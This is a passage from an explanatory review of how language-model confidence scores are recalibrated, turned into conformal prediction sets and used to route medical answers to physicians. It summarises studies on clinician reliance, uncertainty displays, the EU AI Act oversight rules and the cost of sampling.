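Recalibration converts raw scores into probabilities that match the accuracy seen in graded cases. There are three common ways to do it. Histogram binning replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin. Isotonic regression does much the same but never lets a higher score have a lower probability, and merges neighbouring groups where that would happen. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two parameters, a and b, to the score s:

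p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b)))

Here is an invented example with 300 graded answers:

| Raw confidence | Answers | Right | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 82% |
| 90% | 100 | 84 | 84% | 82% |
| 80% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 60% |

Histogram binning reverses the order of the top two groups, and isotonic regression makes them equal. Platt scaling would keep them in their original order as long as its slope, *a*, is positive. The difference between 80% and 84% may well be due to chance, since an accuracy measured on 100 answers can be off by about eight points.

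In *A Study of Calibration as a Measurement of Trustworthiness* (2025), de Oliveira, Garber and colleagues tested nine language models on 13 biomedical data sets covering six tasks, such as extracting the relations between terms in a text. Because some answers were partly right, they used a version of ECE that gives partial credit. The average calibration error was 27.3% for sample consistency, 42.0% for stated confidence and 44.2% for a hybrid of the two. After histogram binning or isotonic regression, the best average errors were between 0.1% and 4.1%.

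Recalibrated scores can have low calibration error without being useful for triage. If a model is right 70% of the time whatever its score, recalibration will turn every score into about 70%, so a reviewer can't use the scores to decide which answers to check first.

Recalibration can reduce calibration error without changing how a model ranks cases. *Calibrated and explainable multiparametric MRI radiomics* tested a model that uses brain scans to distinguish tumours from the effects of treatment. Platt scaling reduced the model's ECE from 0.275 to 0.084 and left its AUROC at 0.887. Isotonic regression reduced ECE slightly further, to 0.077, but lowered AUROC to 0.871, probably because it gave some cases the same score.

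Recalibration can even make decisions worse. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* used language models to predict sepsis, gastric cancer and leukaemia. The models' raw probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 1, and recalibration greatly improved the Brier scores. But Platt scaling squeezed the probabilities into a narrow range, which lowered the net benefit for gastric cancer and acute leukaemia below that of the raw probabilities. Net benefit weighs correct alarms against false ones at cut-offs clinicians might use, and if every probability falls on the same side of a cut-off, every patient gets the same decision.

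Recalibration is most useful when a physician sees the confidence number or when the review cut-off depends on how serious an error would be. It adds nothing if the hospital reviews the least certain tenth of answers, unless the same score corresponds to different accuracy in different specialties. For example, if answers scored 90% are right 95% of the time in dermatology but only 75% of the time in preventive medicine, recalibrating each specialty separately would move the preventive medicine answers up the review list without changing the ranking within each specialty.

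Some models and physicians express confidence in words. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) treats a phrase such as "likely" as a range of probabilities and calculates how often the speaker should have used a different phrase. For example, the method might show that an overconfident radiologist should replace 30% of uses of "likely" with "maybe". It does not identify which 30%, a limitation it shares with recalibrating numerical confidence scores.

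### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives the reviewer a set of possible answers instead of a score. Testoni and Calixto applied it to three 70-billion-parameter models, using questions from six common specialties and a target of 90%, meaning that the set should contain the right answer for 90% of questions. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers each of a group of graded calibration questions 20 times. The researchers used 320 questions per specialty.
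2. Each question gets a score equal to 1 minus the share of samples that chose the correct option. If 17 of 20 samples were correct, the score is 0.15.
3. The researchers sort the scores and find the value that 90% of them do not exceed. This is the threshold, q.
4. The model answers a new question 20 times. Every option for which 1 minus its share of the samples is at most q goes into the set.

Suppose q is 0.65 and the 20 samples for a new question split into 11 for A, 8 for B and 1 for C. The scores are 0.45, 0.60 and 0.95, so the set contains A and B. The set includes an option only if it gets at least 35% of the samples, so no set can have more than two options.

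The method works because the correct option's score on a new question should fall among the lowest 90% of calibration scores about 90% of the time. This holds only if the new questions come from the same population as the calibration questions. A hospital that calibrated on exam questions and then used the method on questions about patients would lose the 90% guarantee.

The table shows the results. Coverage is the share of questions for which the set contained the right answer.

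| Model | Coverage | Average set size | Most common answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.5% | 1.08 | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 93.8% | 1.18 | 89.7% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 90.1% | 1.40 | 79.9% |

OpenBioLLM reached the target by including more answers in its sets. Those sets contained the right answer about ten percentage points more often than the model's most common answer was right. For Llama, the difference was less than three points.

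The cause of Llama's 4.5-point shortfall is unclear. With 870 test questions, chance is unlikely to explain it. Testoni and Calixto attribute it to overconfidence and poor generalization from the calibration questions to the test questions. But harder test questions alone should have lowered coverage for all three models, and DeepSeek's coverage was above the target.

A hospital might let an answer pass when its set has only one option and review the rest. Even with 90% coverage, the share of passing answers that are right may differ from 90%. If none of Llama's sets was empty, about 8% had two options and the rest had one. In that case, between 7% and 16% of the single-option answers were wrong, depending on how many of the two-option sets also missed the right answer.

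Average coverage can also hide a problem in one specialty. If coverage is 92% in five equally common specialties and 80% in the sixth, the average is 90%. OpenBioLLM's coverage was 90.1% overall but 86.2% in infectious diseases, where the prediction set missed the right answer for 20 of 145 questions. This is only weak evidence of a real problem, because even if true coverage were 90% in every specialty, at least one of the six would do this badly about 40% of the time. Its 86.7% coverage on definitions is even less informative, because the percentages suggest there were only 15 such questions.

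Testoni and Calixto report one threshold per model. A hospital could instead calculate a separate threshold for each specialty, aiming for 90% coverage in each. With 320 calibration questions, coverage in a specialty could still be off by about three points.

### How people respond to confidence

The calculation for GPT-4o assumed that the physician corrects every error in the answers sent for review. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) shows why that is optimistic. 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with citations and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

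When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 65% of the time. If reviewers caught errors at that rate, they would correct about 157 of the 241 wrong GPT-4o answers sent to them. About 120 errors would remain, including the 36 that were not sent for review. That is more than three times as many as with perfect review. This estimate may be too optimistic, because the 65% comes only from questions that the physicians had already answered correctly on their own.

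The physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that no citation supported the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that one did. The study did not assign convincing citations at random, so some of this difference may arise because the more plausible errors also had better citations. A high confidence score might have a similar effect, but the study did not test one.

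In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested displayed uncertainty on 192 people who did not work in medicine. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, whose answers were wrong half the time. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw it for the whole answer, for each reasoning step or for each word.

| Uncertainty shown for | Participants' accuracy | Agreed with the model |
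|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.7% | 67.4% |
| Whole answer | 61.7% | 65.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 64.6% | 66.9% |
| Each word | 64.8% | 73.0% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the model more often, and showing uncertainty for each step made them check less. Among people shown uncertainty for each step, 32% clicked on a source link for a typical question, compared with 56% of those who saw no uncertainty. The size of this drop is doubtful, because the paper also gives click rates of 12% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones in the same group, which cannot average 32%.

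The researchers did not choose the uncertainty scores for their quality, and they suspect that overconfident scores were one reason for the lack of improvement. The study therefore shows that displaying typical scores may not help, but it does not settle whether more accurate scores would.

*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* tested ConfiDx, a language model trained to recognize and explain uncertain diagnoses. On 200 hospital cases, experts who used it recognized uncertainty better, but their diagnoses were not substantially more accurate. The model's diagnoses were still useful as a warning, because they differed from the experts' first diagnoses in 42 cases, which included 28 of the experts' 38 errors. Sending those 42 cases to a second physician might have worked better than letting the first decide whether to reconsider.

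A low override rate can also be misleading. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* reports as a success that clinicians overrode only 1.7% of AI predictions made with 90–99% confidence. If 95% of those predictions were right, the clinicians overrode at most about a third of the wrong ones.

Randomized trials have tested displays of uncertainty with pharmacists. One is *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025). In a related trial, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, the task was to compare images of medication. Checking a pill's colour and shape is quite different from judging a written diagnosis, so results from such tasks may not apply to language models.

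### Routing in practice and rules on oversight

Some products route answers by score, but there is little evidence that they reduce errors. *Can AI Grade Its Own Work?* (de Oliveira, Hwang and Nanavati, 2025) describes a toolkit from the health data company IQVIA that scores each output of a language model and can send inconsistent ones to a person first. This is a vendor's description of its own product, not a trial. *ConfTriage* (2026) proposes a system that passes uncertain lung nodules to a specialist. The system agreed with the radiologists' consensus about as well as individual radiologists did, but the test used an existing data set.

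*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), conducted in a primary care clinic, found no association between the model's confidence or entropy and the accuracy of its diagnoses, although its confidence rose over time. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a score should be tested on real consultations before it is used to choose which ones a physician reads.

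The law may also limit how many answers can go unreviewed. Boie and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, the people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the risk of relying on it too much, and override its output. The article does not set a confidence cut-off. According to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others.

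### Cost, delay and access

| Method | Extra work for each answer | Access to the answering model |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A few words or one short request | Text only |
| Token probability | Almost none | Token probabilities |
| Agreement among ten answers | About ten more answers, and a comparison of meanings for free text | Text only |
| Conformal prediction from samples | 20 answers | Text only |
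| Two-phase Verification | One question and two answers for each claim | Text only |
| Linear probe | Almost none | Internal activity |

All of these methods need graded cases to set a reliable cut-off, and conformal prediction also needs them to build its sets.

Sampling ten answers to each of the 2,522 exam questions would take 25,220 requests, and conformal prediction with 20 samples per question would take 50,440. Bentegeac and colleagues consider sampling impractical in a clinic. They also say, incorrectly, that semantic entropy is incompatible with commercial cloud models, although the obstetrics study ran it on GPT-4o. The delay from sampling is a problem when a physician is waiting for an answer, as GPT-5 needed almost 16 minutes for ten answers in the ultrasound study. It matters much less when a hospital processes thousands of old reports overnight.

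A hospital could also use token probabilities to find the 713 doubtful answers, then draw ten samples for only those. This would take 7,130 extra requests instead of 25,220, but it could not catch the 36 errors that the token probabilities had missed. The sampling would be worthwhile if it safely removed enough correct answers from review. At three minutes per answer, a physician would need about 36 hours to review all 713, and removing 100 of them would save five hours.
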